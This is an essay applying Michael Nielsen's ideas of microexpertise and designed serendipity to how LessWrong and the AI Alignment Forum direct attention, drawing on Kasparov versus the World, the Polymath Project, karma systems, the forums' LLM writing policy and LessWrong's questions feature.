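# Microexpertise and designed serendipity on AI alignment research forums

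## What Nielsen means by microexpertise and designed serendipity

Microexpertise and designed serendipity are concepts from Michael Nielsen's *Reinventing Discovery* (2011), a book about how the internet changes the way scientists work together. A person has microexpertise when they know at least as much as the leading experts about one narrow topic, though not about the field as a whole. Designed serendipity is an arrangement that makes lucky matches between problems and the people who can solve them happen routinely.

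AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, including systems more capable than the people in charge. Many alignment researchers publish and argue on two connected websites. LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning and AI, founded in 2009 and relaunched in 2017. The same team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 for technical alignment research. A fair test of whether Nielsen's terms apply to these sites needs his exact definitions, because looser ones would fit almost any busy website.

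Nielsen's argument starts from the scarcity of expert attention, which he called "the ultimate scarce resource in scientific research" in *Doing science online* (2009), an after-dinner talk to quantum information researchers. His example is a researcher who needs a small result just outside her own specialty. Proving it would take her days or weeks, but somebody else could do it in minutes if she knew who that was and could get their attention. Two weeks later, in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* (2009), Nielsen named this the "annoying little conjecture" problem and added that finding the right person often takes as much work as solving the problem alone.

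Nielsen's book is about whether online tools can routinely remove that labour. He thinks they can, and that the consequences are enormous. In an earlier essay, *Building a better collective memory*, he forecast that the process of discovery would change more in twenty years than in the previous three hundred. Thomas Vogt (2012), in a review of *Reinventing Discovery*, agreed that some scientific problems suit online collaboration but called the claim that it will redefine the relationship between science and society "an unsubstantiated exaggeration". Nielsen's claim about matching problems to people is narrower and can be true even if his forecast is wrong.

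### Microexpertise: Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a game over the internet, hosted by Microsoft, against anyone who wanted to vote on the moves. Each side had a day per move, and the World Team played whichever move got the most votes. Nielsen recounts in *Kasparov versus the World* (2007) that about 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part, with some 5,000 voting on a typical move. Many were weak players, and on one occasion 2.4% of the votes went to illegal moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he said that he had spent more energy on this game than on any other in his career, and that he often could not tell who was ahead. *The Kasparov-World Game* (Haworth and Karrer, 2000) describes it as the first time any group had tried to form on the web and then solve shared problems against fixed, short deadlines.

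No member of the World Team was as strong as Kasparov. Nielsen explains in the book that chess has so many possible positions that a good player can know a small region of the game as well as the champion does, or better. With enough such players on a team, someone is likely to know the region the game has reached.

Nielsen's main example is the tenth move. Irina Krush, then fifteen and the US women's champion, was one of four young players whom Microsoft had appointed to advise the voters. Kasparov had just retreated a knight. The usual reply was to castle, but White had done well against it in recent games. Krush instead proposed moving the queen to e6, where it attacked two White pawns. Nobody had played the move in a recorded game, and Kasparov later called it "a great move". *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) reports that she had found it while looking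 at positions on an old pocket chess set, had shown it to two grandmasters who trained her, and had studied it for over a week before Kasparov's retreat made it playable. To win support for it, she introduced the idea on the game's forum and wrote to a fellow adviser, Elisabeth Paehtz. The move won with 53% of the vote.

Kasparov would normally have beaten Krush easily, but that week she knew more than he did about that position, which is enough to count as microexpertise.

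Vogt compares the idea to golf, where a team of amateurs might beat a professional if the team could count its best shot at every hole. Golfers can easily see which ball is nearest the flag, but in chess somebody has to work out which suggestion is best, and Krush did much of that work. She built a public tree of moves and countermoves, with the best arguments and refutations for each line, drawing on the forum and on her correspondence with stronger players, including a club of Russian grandmasters. Nielsen says the tree saved people from re-examining lines that others had already refuted and gave voters a common point of reference. From move 10 to move 50, the World Team played Krush's recommendation every time, even when the other three advisers disagreed with her. The tree is a small example of what Nielsen calls an architecture of attention, the tools and rules that determine who looks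 at which problem, and when.

### Designed serendipity: from Grossmann to Polymath

Einstein spent 1907 to 1914 trying to bring gravity into his theory of relativity. According to Science News' *Einstein's genius changed science's perception of gravity*, he had to learn new mathematics and give up the belief that Euclid's geometry describes reality accurately. He needed a geometry of curved spaces. Much of it already existed, since mathematicians had long been developing techniques for non-Euclidean surfaces, as The Conversation's *The art and beauty of general relativity* explains. Einstein found this work because he happened to be friends with a mathematician, Marcel Grossmann, who pointed him to what Bernhard Riemann had begun in the nineteenth century.

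That was serendipity without design. Nielsen wants arrangements that make people like Grossmann turn up routinely, and "routinely" is the key word in his definition. The test of a website is therefore how often a problem posted there reaches someone who can solve it, since one lucky encounter proves little. Kasparov's game only partly qualifies, because Nielsen attributes the World Team's coordination partly to design and partly to luck.

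The Polymath Project is a closer example. In January 2009, Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medalist, invited readers of his blog to work together in the comments on a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem concerns noughts and crosses on a many-dimensional board. Roughly, any set that fills a fixed fraction of the squares, however small, must contain a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. Gowers hoped to prove one special case by a method he had in mind, and put the chance of success at "substantially less than 100%".

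According to Gilding's (2012) review of Nielsen's book, seven hours passed before anyone commented. A Canadian academic went first, followed by an Arizona high-school teacher and Terence Tao, a Fields medallist like Gowers. In a talk also titled *Reinventing Discovery*, Nielsen (2010) said that 27 people wrote 800 comments, totalling 170,000 words, over 37 days. The 37 days match the time from the project's opening on 1 February to Gowers's announcement on 10 March that the problem was probably solved. The other figures depend on what is counted. Nielsen's *The Polymath project*, dated 20 March 2009, reported more than 1,000 comments across Gowers's and Tao's blogs and 23 people credited with notable mathematical contributions. The project exceeded its goal by proving the full theorem, using a different route from the one Gowers had proposed. The proof appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics*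 under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

In his 2010 talk, Nielsen argued that the expertise was latent in the mathematical community, and that blogs and a wiki activated it by coordinating people's attention. This is plausible, but Gowers had expected dozens of contributors and reported that the number settled to "a handful, all of whom I knew personally". He also wrote more of the numbered comments than anyone else. Polymath is therefore stronger evidence for fast open collaboration among acquaintances than for finding an unknown Grossmann.

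Later Polymath projects had mixed results. Polymath5 failed to solve the Erdős discrepancy problem, though Tao used some of the project's arguments when he solved it in 2015. Polymath8 improved an earlier bound on prime gaps by proving that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 4,680. It then lowered the bound to 246 with the help of techniques that James Maynard had developed outside the project.

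### Conversational critical mass, and what crowds do when they average

Gowers said that Polymath's pace was to that of normal research "as driving is to pushing a car". Nielsen explains this with a third concept, conversational critical mass, which is the point at which each idea in a discussion prompts enough further ideas to keep the discussion going. A person working alone drops most ideas because they lead nowhere. In a good group, someone else can take a few of those ideas a step further, and a third person can continue from there.

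The metaphor and the arithmetic both come from nuclear physics, though the use of the arithmetic here is the writer's own. If each useful comment prompts an average of *r* further useful comments, and *r* is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − *r*) comments, including the opening idea. That makes two comments at *r* = 0.5 and ten at *r* = 0.9. Once *r* passes 1, the expected total has no limit. Small changes in how readily people reply can therefore determine whether a thread dies out or stays active.

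Gowers's ground rules, which Nielsen reproduced before the project began, read like an attempt to increase *r*. Gowers wanted comments to be short and easy to follow, and he welcomed half-formed ideas. He asked anyone tempted to go away for two weeks and come back with a polished answer to say briefly why the question looked answerable instead. Nielsen drew a parallel with open-source software, where the most common contribution changes a single line of code. Larger contributions still account for most of the code, but he guessed that the small ones keep up momentum and morale.

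Microexpertise, designed serendipity and conversational critical mass differ from the wisdom of crowds, in which many people guess a quantity, such as the weight of an ox, and the average is closer to the truth than most of the guesses. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it also dilutes the rare informed answer. If one visitor in a thousand has seen the ox on the scales, her answer hardly moves the mean. Microexpertise is useful only when the group identifies that visitor and listens to her. Designed serendipity aims to bring her to the ox in the first place, whereas an average needs only guessers whose errors are independent. Conversational critical mass requires people to react to one another, which tends to spoil an average by making their errors alike.

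### A toy model

The following model is the writer's own, not Nielsen's. A problem needs five separate insights. Each reader has a 1% chance of holding any given one, independently of the other readers and of the other four insights. A lone reader then holds all five with a probability of one in ten billion. Among *n* readers, the chance that at least one holds a given insight is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that all five are present somewhere in the audience is

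(1 − 0.99ⁿ)⁵.

The chance is about 10% with 100 readers and about 97% with 500. A large forum benefits from this steep rise only if enough of its members open the post. If only one in five of 500 members does, the post has 100 readers and the chance is again about 10%.

Now suppose the 100 who open it are the members with the most relevant background, and each has a 5% chance of holding any given insight. The figure returns to 97%. Good steering helps as much here as an audience five times the size, and it takes far less of everybody's time.

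The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. People on one forum read the same posts and often come from the same few institutions. If the 500 readers fall into 50 groups of ten, and the members of each group all know the same things, the forum has only 50 independent chances of holding each insight, and the probability of having all five drops to about 1%. Overlap between the insights raises the probability. If the same 1% of people hold all five, 100 readers will include such a person 63% of the time, but then the problem needed only one ordinary expert. The model also assumes that a person who holds an insight sees that it applies and posts it, and that the others recognise it as right. Nielsen calls the common knowledge and standards that allow this recognition "shared praxis".

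### Was it knowledge, search or Krush?

Chess may be a misleading example of microexpertise. A player who examines more positions finds better moves, so fifty people exploring fifty branches could outdo one person even if all fifty knew exactly the same things. Nobody has tested whether ten copies of Krush would have played worse than ten different players of her strength. Her own account gives the objection some support, because she found the queen move by analysing positions for this game, not by recalling something she already knew. Later moves could have come from other players' special knowledge or just from their examining positions she had not. According to Krush and Regan, the grandmaster Jonathan Speelman proposed the fifteenth move, and an e-mail from another grandmaster, Alexander Khalifman, moved Krush towards the sixteenth.

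Gowers had separated the two mechanisms before Polymath began, in the essay that Nielsen excerpted. He argued first that the more people think about a problem, the likelier it is that one of them has a lucky idea. His second argument was that different people know different things, such as a trick that works on one type of subproblem, or that a lemma somebody hopes to prove is known to be false. Kasparov's game is decent evidence for the first argument and weak evidence for the second, which rests more on cases like Grossmann's. A forum can increase the chance of a lucky idea by getting more hours from competent people, and it hardly matters which people, but microexpertise helps only if the particular person who has it sees the post.

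The crowd's contribution is also open to question. Some commentators said that the game was really Kasparov versus Krush, and Kasparov himself said that he had been playing Smart Chess, her management team. Krush rejected this and pointed to how much her recommendations owed to other people. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, had crushed a World Team that also chose its moves by internet vote, so voting alone was plainly not enough. But the comparison cannot isolate Krush's part, because the 1999 match added official advisers and a discussion forum as well as her tree. On any reasonable reading of the players' ratings, she could not have managed alone.

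Nielsen accepts most of this objection. He thinks Krush recommended better moves than stronger players did because she had the best view of everyone's ideas. He also thinks such a facilitator needs the community's respect but does not have to be its strongest contributor. By 2009 he had made it a general rule that every successful project of this kind has someone at its centre who spends a great deal of time building and maintaining the community.

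Relying on one such person can lead a group to pass over a better answer. On move 54, Krush recommended giving up a pawn, and the voters followed her. Étienne Bacrot, another adviser, had recommended a queen move. Endgame tablebases, which hold the exact result of every position with few enough pieces, later showed that Bacrot's move would have drawn and that the pawn sacrifice lost. (Vogt puts the turning point at move 51, when someone tampered with the vote, but the tablebases still show a draw at that point.)

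The figure of 50,000 players also overstates how many people contributed substantially. For much of the game, the serious analysis came from a handful of masters and some dozens of amateurs with chess software, a group not much larger than Polymath's. The two cases support a more modest claim than the book's, about a few dozen engaged people and somebody who sorts their ideas. A forum for a small research field has a better chance of matching that description.

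Nielsen has written about AI since, but he appears not to have published anything applying either concept to LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, so the comparison is this report's own. His *Projects timeline* lists essays on the existential risk from artificial superintelligence in 2023 and 2025, and a February 2026 essay, *Which Future?*, on aligning civilisation as a whole. In the 2025 essay he argues that much alignment work may be counterproductive, because the danger lies in the power that superintelligent systems would give whoever uses them. He might well dispute that the two forums are working on the right problem.

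## How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum direct attention

A forum's architecture of attention includes its front page, sorting rule, and notifications, and the people who can promote or reject posts. Nielsen wants it to direct participants to the tasks where they have the greatest comparative advantage, meaning the tasks where their help is worth most compared with whatever else they could be doing. Polymath hardly needed such an architecture, since a few dozen people could follow the whole conversation. Nobody can read everything on a site with thousands of posts, and at that size, Nielsen writes, the important thing is "what we get to ignore".

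Most large projects direct people's attention by giving them fixed jobs. The 138 physicists whose work at CERN led to the discovery of the Z boson in 1983 had set roles, such as cooling the particle beam or interpreting the results. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, nobody assigns readers to posts. Display rules and moderators' choices mostly determine which posts get attention.

### Four patterns and a programming contest

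Nielsen found four patterns in the open-source software projects that grew large. Their members split the work into modules that people can tackle separately, encourage small contributions, make earlier work easy to reuse, and use signals such as scores to show people where to look.

Splitting up the work takes deliberate effort. *Conscious modularity and scaling open collaboration* (Nielsen, 2009) gives the example of the Apache web server, whose developers inherited code from a US supercomputing centre, found it too monolithic for a scattered team, and redesigned all of it. Linux went through crises in 1998 and 2002 because contributors thought the project was accepting their code too slowly. According to *Notes on Reinventing Discovery* (Scattered Thoughts, 2016), Linus Torvalds had become a bottleneck, and the project recovered by handing reviews to lieutenants who each specialised in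 some areas.

For signals, the best example is a contest run by MathWorks, the company behind the programming language MATLAB. Ned Gulley, in *In Praise of Tweaking* (2004), describes how it worked. About twice a year from 1999, the company set a problem too hard for anyone to solve perfectly in a week, such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Contestants submitted code, and a computer ran it on hidden test cases and immediately published both the code and its score. For the round-trip problem the score was

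score = *k*₁ · distance + *k*₂ · e^(*k*₃*t*),

where *t* is the running time and a lower score is better. The organisers tuned the three constants for each contest so that neither slow programs nor fast but dull ones would win.

Anyone could open the leading entry, change it and resubmit it under their own name. Gulley's example is a line of code that lists the numbers from one to ten. A contestant who knew how to make that line run faster could take first place without understanding the rest of the program, which is a clear example of microexpertise. In one contest, on working out the shape of a molecule, 977 entries passed the tests and 90 of them held the lead at some point, often after changing a single line of the previous leader's code. Occasionally someone found a much better algorithm, and the other contestants switched to it and began refining it.

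The score is a good signal because contestants don't have to trust each other's judgement, or even like each other, to use it. MathWorks' *Agent vs. Agent* describes rerunning the contest with AI agents as the players. One agent tended to invent new methods and another tended to tune other agents' code, and the scores still improved over time.

Robert, a software engineer who joined the LessWrong team in 2022, wrote that under some models of the alignment problem there is currently no feedback loop, so researchers can spend a long time on work that turns out to be irrelevant. Without that feedback, people have to judge the work themselves. Scattered Thoughts points out that Krush and Torvalds acted as expert scoring systems for their projects, deciding what to keep. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, thousands of voters and a few moderators share this job.

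### One place to talk

By 2016, LessWrong had lost many of its best writers to personal blogs. Anna Salamon (2016), in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, argued that this was a serious loss. She believed that the world faces a deadly puzzle, that her community had some chance of helping to solve it, and that doing so would require people to build on each other's thinking about AI safety and much else. To do that, they needed a single conversation in which people reply to one another, share terms, rely on established arguments, and either answer or accept corrections. They also needed one set of posts that everyone could assume everyone else had read. Salamon thought LessWrong had once provided this and that nothing had replaced it.

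A single site helps with matching, because someone with an odd problem can post it there without working out which of thirty blogs the right person reads. Most of Salamon's argument, though, concerns shared reading, which is closer to Nielsen's shared praxis than to microexpertise. Shared reading helps people recognise a good answer quickly, but it also creates the overlap in knowledge that reduced the group's chances in the toy model.

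One commenter raised a more practical objection, arguing that LessWrong had lost Robin Hanson at the very start by insisting on a central hub, and that Scott Alexander's blog now dwarfed the site. This commenter wanted a site that linked to good writing wherever it appeared. The relaunch plan, *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017), went some way towards this. Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace and Matthew Graves, who ran the project, offered to copy trusted authors' blog posts to the site automatically and let those authors moderate the discussion beneath them.

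There is also limited evidence that the Polymath projects influenced the relaunch. Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, later wrote a post presenting the site as a platform on which to build new technologies for intellectual progress. When a reader suggested comparing it with Polymath, someone replied that they had looked into Polymath "a bit" and that it had been "a significant inspiration for LW 2.0". The wording suggests that the commenter was an insider, but their identity is uncertain, and they didn't mention Nielsen or say which features Polymath inspired. The reply is not enough to show that anyone designed LessWrong around Nielsen's ideas.

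EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* traces the Alignment Forum to the Agent Foundations Forum, a narrower site that opened around 2015 for one theoretical approach to alignment. The teams behind that site and LessWrong wanted researchers with other approaches to join the discussion. They announced a beta version on 10 July 2018 and launched the Alignment Forum on 29 October. Its founders said their first priority was to avert catastrophe from unaligned AI, and the best way for them to help was to build a hub where established researchers could talk and new ones could learn. Twenty years earlier they might have started a conference or a journal, but they expected a forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review.

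In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) said that a core goal of the design was to make it easier for newcomers to start technical alignment research. This goal was in tension with the forum's other purpose of giving the 50 to 100 people then working in the field a place to talk without explaining the basics. The team addressed this by letting everyone read but restricting who could write.

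### How a post reaches readers

On LessWrong, moderators check a newcomer's first post before it appears. A post's place on the front page depends on its karma and age, so even popular posts sink as newer ones arrive. Readers can cast an ordinary vote or a strong one, and votes from users with more karma count for more.

The 2017 plan had proposed a more ambitious system called Eigenkarma, in which a user's voting weight would depend on how many other trustworthy users had upvoted them. In symbols, if *a*ᵢⱼ is the number of upvotes that user *j* has given user *i*, then user *i*'s weight is

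*w*ᵢ = *c* · Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ,

where *c* is a constant. The definition looks circular because every weight depends on the others, but a computer can solve all the equations together, and Google's PageRank ranks web pages on the same principle. One reader objected that groups would game the system by voting for each other. The simpler rule that LessWrong uses keeps the main idea, which is that people whom the community already rates highly get more say over what it reads next.

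Three other features work more slowly than the front page. Moderators curate a small number of posts that they think deserve a wide audience. Tags group posts by subject, and readers can ask to see more or less of a given tag. Once a year, users nominate, review and vote on posts from the previous calendar year, which gives good work another chance after the initial excitement has passed. For a hard research problem, the tags and the annual review probably matter more than a day at the top of the front page, because the person with the needed knowledge may not visit that day.

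The Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's accounts and database but has its own membership requirements. Its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), put the membership at about 50 to 100 people. The team is likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited about someone's work. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join.

| Who writes | Where | What happens |
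|---|---|---|
| A member | Alignment Forum | The post or comment appears on both sites at once |
| A non-member | Alignment Forum | The submission waits for review, which may take a few days |
| Any LessWrong user | LessWrong | The text appears on LessWrong, and a member or administrator can promote it to the Alignment Forum |

Authors whose work gets promoted can reply to the members who discuss it. They also begin to earn Alignment Forum karma, a separate score that gives their votes weight on that site. An unknown person with a useful piece of knowledge can therefore join the discussion there, but only if a member notices them on LessWrong first.

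### Keeping out machine-written text

AI has made moderation much harder. By March 2025, LessWrong's *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* reported a growing number of submissions that looked at least partly machine-written. It barred first-time writers from submitting any AI text. Established users could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything they posted, and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. AI agents could post only if a human collaborator vouched for the work, unless the agent had little-known information that it believed would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

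The team tightened these rules in 2026. *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* (2026) requires authors to put text that a model wrote or heavily edited inside a labelled block. An automated detector now rejects suspect posts by established users as well as newcomers. A new member who read through the moderators' rejections that year wrote in *A letter to the editor* that the number of posts rejected as AI-written was surprising.

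The team's main argument is that a post should be testimony. If an author writes "I was surprised by this", readers should be able to assume that a person was surprised. One moderator cared more that an author who publishes a sentence implicitly vouches that it is worth reading. This affects how readers allocate attention, because when writing took hours, the existence of a long post was weak evidence that somebody thought it mattered. A model can now produce one in seconds, so readers and moderators need other evidence.

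A researcher who dictates drafts and has Gemini tidy them objected that the label would lead people to skip his work, and that several of his widely read posts would have needed it. Moderators replied that light editing of dictated text was fine and that the detector would not have flagged any of those posts. Another author, who used Claude in the same way, said he was two-thirds of the way through a long series and saw no loss of quality. He later reported that the transcripts were "basically useless" to other readers and that he was replacing nearly every sentence. This is only one case, but it supports the moderators' doubts about how well authors judge their own AI-assisted writing.

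The policy makes designed serendipity harder. Someone outside the field may know one useful thing but write poor English, and AI could help them explain it clearly. The rule for first-time writers takes that help away from the kind of contributor Nielsen most wants to reach. The rule may still be justified, given how much machine-written text the moderators must handle.

### Modules, small contributions and reuse

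Neither Nielsen nor the forums' builders have assessed the two sites against his four patterns. The sites do poorly on modularity. The Alignment Forum launched with three series of introductory posts, including *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Publishing about a post a day, each with its own comment section, divided the reading into manageable pieces. It didn't divide the research problem into parts that different people could solve and then fit together, as the Apache developers had done with their code. Polymath wasn't modular either, and its single line of discussion probably couldn't have grown much larger, according to Scattered Thoughts. The forums can hold many more conversations than Polymath did, but somebody still has to combine the results.

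LessWrong and the Alignment Forum do better on small contributions. The Alignment Forum's FAQ welcomes any thought that a researcher would mention to a colleague in the lab, and a member can promote a single comment from LessWrong without promoting the rest of the thread. In just under three years, several hundred researchers wrote about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day. The 34 beta users who answered a survey before the launch had predicted about one post and three comments a day for themselves.

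Those totals also give a rough figure for the *r* of conversational critical mass. With 9,000 comments spread over 11,000 posts and comments, each contribution drew about 0.82 replies on average, and the average thread had 5.5 contributions including the post. Counting comments that stayed on LessWrong would raise the figure, though some replies surely added nothing. Still, most posts seem to get a short discussion, though a few could get much longer ones. Polymath, by contrast, drew hundreds of comments on one problem.

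Forum users can build on earlier work because posts stay online, authors link to earlier arguments, and tags collect posts by subject. But they have no easy way to improve another person's post and make the new version the one that everyone reads. MathWorks contestants routinely did this with each other's entries. In a comment reproduced in Gwern's *Proposal*, Habryka said he wanted LessWrong to produce more wiki-style writing, with pages that authors keep improving. He noted that the site had a good wiki for its tags but had never let people make personal wiki pages, mainly because readers would have nowhere to find them. He thought listing the pages on a user's profile wouldn't really "allocate attention".

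The forum's own reading list became a problem because it still directed readers' attention after it was out of date. A newcomer who found the FAQ in late 2021 took its advice literally and began with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top. He found it a confusing introduction and didn't realise there was anything important to read beyond the four series listed. A later commenter complained that the list had become even more outdated and had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

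### What karma measures

Karma is the forums' nearest equivalent to the MathWorks score, but that score measured how well a program performed, while karma reflects whether readers liked a post or wanted others to see it. A vote doesn't show whether the reader could solve the problem in the post.

Suppose a narrow technical question gets 20 upvotes from 100 readers, while a general essay gets 100 upvotes from 2,000. The essay earns far more karma, even though 20% of the question's readers upvoted it, compared with 5% of the essay's.

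A commenter on *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* saw a related flaw in users' total karma, which rewards people for writing a lot. He suggested the formula

*K* = (*U* − 3*D*) · *P*^0.3 / *R*,

where *U* and *D* are a user's weighted upvotes and downvotes, *P* is the number of posts and comments they have written, and *R* is how many times people have read them. If someone writes eight times as much at the same quality and with the same readership per item, ordinary karma rises eightfold. Under this formula the votes and the reads cancel, and *K* rises by only 8^0.3, or about 1.9 times. Applied to the two invented posts, with no downvotes, the formula gives the question 0.20 and the essay 0.05, which reverses their order.

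Another commenter replied that people don't vote independently, because a reader who sees a post with a high score may not bother to upvote it. Dividing by reads would then punish popular posts, including those that bring in people from outside the community. He also didn't want to penalise specialised writing that only a few people would read, and said he had no solution.

Even a perfect version of either formula would only rank posts for the average reader. Nielsen's book quotes a question about the density of certain families of sets, which Ryan O'Donnell, a Polymath participant, called "dumb". The question was so specialised that it could have interested very few people, but those people were already reading the thread, where a question could get an answer within minutes or hours. On a page ranked by votes, it would probably have moved too far down to be noticed before the right person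 visited.

Karma indirectly improves the odds that a problem reaches someone who can solve it, because posts that rise get more readers, which made a large difference in the toy model. This works when many people find a problem interesting and the necessary knowledge is scattered thinly among them, but it works badly when nearly everyone finds the problem dull and one particular person could solve it in an afternoon, which was the case that originally worried Nielsen.

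The Alignment Forum's membership rules direct attention better, because they put technical posts in front of people with relevant background. But they select for standing in alignment research as a whole, and someone with the relevant microexpertise may have no standing in the field. The beta survey also suggests that the forum's first users weren't looking for technical ideas from outside the field. On a scale from 1 (one post a year) to 5 (a third of all posts), they gave new theoretical alignment research 4.4 and technical ideas with no clear connection to alignment 2.2, even though the question described such ideas as likely to interest regulars. That preference is reasonable for a specialist forum, and an outside idea that somebody had already applied to alignment would have fallen into a different category. But someone has to make the connection first, and that person is unlikely to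 come across the idea if it never appears on the forum.

Tags have a similar limitation. A geometer will find a post through the geometry tag only if its writer realised that the problem involves geometry. Einstein didn't know what to search for until Grossmann told him. Scattered Thoughts suggests signals for the kind of help a piece of work needs, such as a marker for new code that nobody has tried to speed up. Ruby suggested a marketplace where people could pay for literature reviews, tutoring or full research projects. Potential helpers would learn more from either than from a karma score.

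Journals are an older way of doing some of this matching. An editor who receives a paper normally looks for someone who knows enough about its subject to check it, and writes to that person. The Alignment Forum's founders chose something faster than a journal, but *An Alignment Journal* announces plans for one, run by an editorial board of alignment researchers. Its advisers include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute.

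## Finding the person who can answer a research question

Nielsen's *What economics can tell us about scientific collaboration* (2008) examines whether a market could match any research problem, however small, with an expert, as an editor does. He treats joint research as a trade in expert attention. In a collaboration market, each researcher would work where they have a comparative advantage. Scientists mostly arrange such trades by word of mouth, which Nielsen compares to the way our ancestors traded goods.

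### Alice, Bob and the chemistry problem

Nielsen borrows his reasoning from the economist David Ricardo, who argued in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good they give up to make another. If Alice has to give up growing 20 tonnes of potatoes to build a car and Bob only 2, both gain when Bob trades Alice a car for anything between 2 and 20 tonnes.

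In the scientific version, Alice is a physicist whose problem needs 100 hours of physics and some chemistry. The chemistry would take her 200 hours, mostly spent learning the basics, but Bob, a chemist, could do it in 10. If they collaborate, she gets two thirds of the credit for the paper and he gets one third. Working alone, Bob writes a chemistry paper every 110 hours. The returns below are credit divided by time, with a whole paper counted as 1.

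| | Working alone | Working together |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 300 hours for full credit, or 0.33 per 100 hours | 100 hours for two thirds, or 0.67 per 100 hours |
| Bob | 110 hours for full credit, or 0.91 per 100 hours | 10 hours for one third, or 3.33 per 100 hours |

Both gain as long as Bob's share is between about 9% and 67%. Bob doesn't have to be good at chemistry in absolute terms. If he is a beginner who needs 100 hours for Alice's problem and 1,100 for a paper of his own, the range is the same.

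The example leaves out the time Alice and Bob need to find each other and reach a common understanding of the problem. This overhead can easily make the collaboration not worthwhile (the calculations here are not Nielsen's). The chemistry takes Bob only 10 hours, but at the original split of credit, he is better off working alone once the overhead passes 27 hours each. Alice could offer him more of the credit, but above about 46 hours each, no split benefits them both.

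Nielsen knew that such markets would be hard to build. Research problems are one-off goods, strangers have little reason to trust each other, and there is no currency for attention. He was encouraged by eBay, which had made a market in very specialised goods by adding search and reputation tools, and by open-source software. In a follow-up post, he described reading questions on programming forums that looked hard to him, then seeing someone reply forty minutes later that the answer was easy. Often the reply relied on knowledge that neither he nor the questioner had. He admitted that most open-source projects fail, and that for the biggest scientific problems it may be impossible to say who has an advantage.

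In reply to that post, a journal editor wrote that his journal had a discussion forum for each laboratory method it published, but readers almost never used the forums, even when an article was very popular. The few questions readers posted rarely got an answer. He thought busy researchers had no reason to search thousands of articles for questions they could answer, and people with a stalled experiment couldn't wait six months for the right person to see their question. Nielsen added two more causes, fear of being scooped and poor community design.

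InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly in 2001, comes closer to a working market. Organisations post a research problem with a cash reward, and people anywhere can submit solutions. Nielsen's book describes a charity in India that offered $20,000 for the design of a cheap solar-powered wireless router. The winner, Zacary Brown, was a software engineer in Texas whose hobby was building solar-powered radio equipment. This is a much clearer example of microexpertise than the Kasparov game, because Brown had the knowledge before he saw the problem. The problem also suited a market, because the charity could describe what it wanted in a few pages and could tell fairly easily whether a design met that description.

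### LessWrong's questions feature

LessWrong launched a questions feature on 7 December 2018. As on Quora or Stack Exchange, one person could ask a question and others could reply. The team also hoped that researchers would post large questions, other users would break them into smaller ones, and people whom no organisation had hired would spend days or weeks on the pieces. Before the launch, one reader illustrated the idea with the sum (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) + 6 × 7. One user works out 4 + 5, another works out 6 × 7, and others combine the results. Arithmetic suits this method because everyone knows in advance what the pieces are and how they fit together.

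In *Thoughts on Q&A so far?*, a discussion a few weeks after the launch, users raised problems that would persist. One found the questions either quite good or "stunningly mediocre" and wanted rules about what belonged on the site. A member of the team preferred to let people ask freely and filter afterwards. Another user pointed out that the front page favored fast answers, since most readers saw a question once and never came back for a careful answer posted a week later. Somebody else thought the format encouraged armchair reasoning. To answer whether anti-malaria charities destroy local anti-malaria businesses, for example, this user thought it would be more useful to start by listing the local businesses.

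*Review of Q&A* (Ruby, 2019), an internal document that the team later published, is the best record of what happened. Ruby (Ruben Bloom) was then on trial with the team and warned that the views were his own. By 11 March 2019, after 94 days, 59 people had posted 94 questions and 117 people had posted 191 answers. Including commenters, 226 people had taken part. That is one question a day and about two answers per question, which would be a respectable start for an ordinary question site.

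Most of the questions, however, asked for recommendations, personal advice or opinions, such as which self-help had worked for people or how to improve one's English pronunciation. At most a couple of dozen called for solid research. Only about ten, or fewer, were open research questions of the kind the team had built the feature for, such as how Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people aim at it) interacts with the standard method of training neural networks. The team and its friends had asked around half of those research questions, so everyone else had contributed about five in three months.

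Ruby's counts of questions and answers don't show how often a hard question reached someone who could solve it. Only about five questions came from outside the team's circle, so a success rate would have meant little anyway. Researchers didn't bring their problems to the feature, so it never properly tested designed serendipity.

### Why researchers stayed away

Ruby noticed that the popular questions took a few minutes to write, and that many people could answer them in one sitting from what they already knew. The vision required "a new and effortful thing" from both askers and answerers, but the page looked like sites where people go to relax.

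Microexpertise is supposed to reduce the effort of answering a question, because the right person finds the answer easy. Ruby mentions this only in passing, as a fluke in which the answerer happens to be an expert in a niche area. He was mostly planning for people of general ability to do the research. That is a different service from the one Nielsen saw on programming forums, and it takes more work. Finding someone quickly hardly matters if they then need two weeks to produce an answer.

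Payment could in principle buy those two weeks, but Ruby thought people would discount any reward they weren't sure of winning. Trust was another obstacle. An asker can check a piece of mathematics, but checking a literature review may take a large fraction of the work of writing it. Another planning document, *List of Q&A Assumptions and Uncertainties*, asked whether an evaluator could judge a contribution just by reading it or would have to redo serious work, and whether anyone would be willing to.

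He also suspected that researchers' problems didn't divide into separate questions. Researchers often had a deep, vague question and wanted someone to become an expert on the topic whom they could keep questioning. A public thread made this exchange slow, especially if several strangers were working at once and all needed the asker's time.

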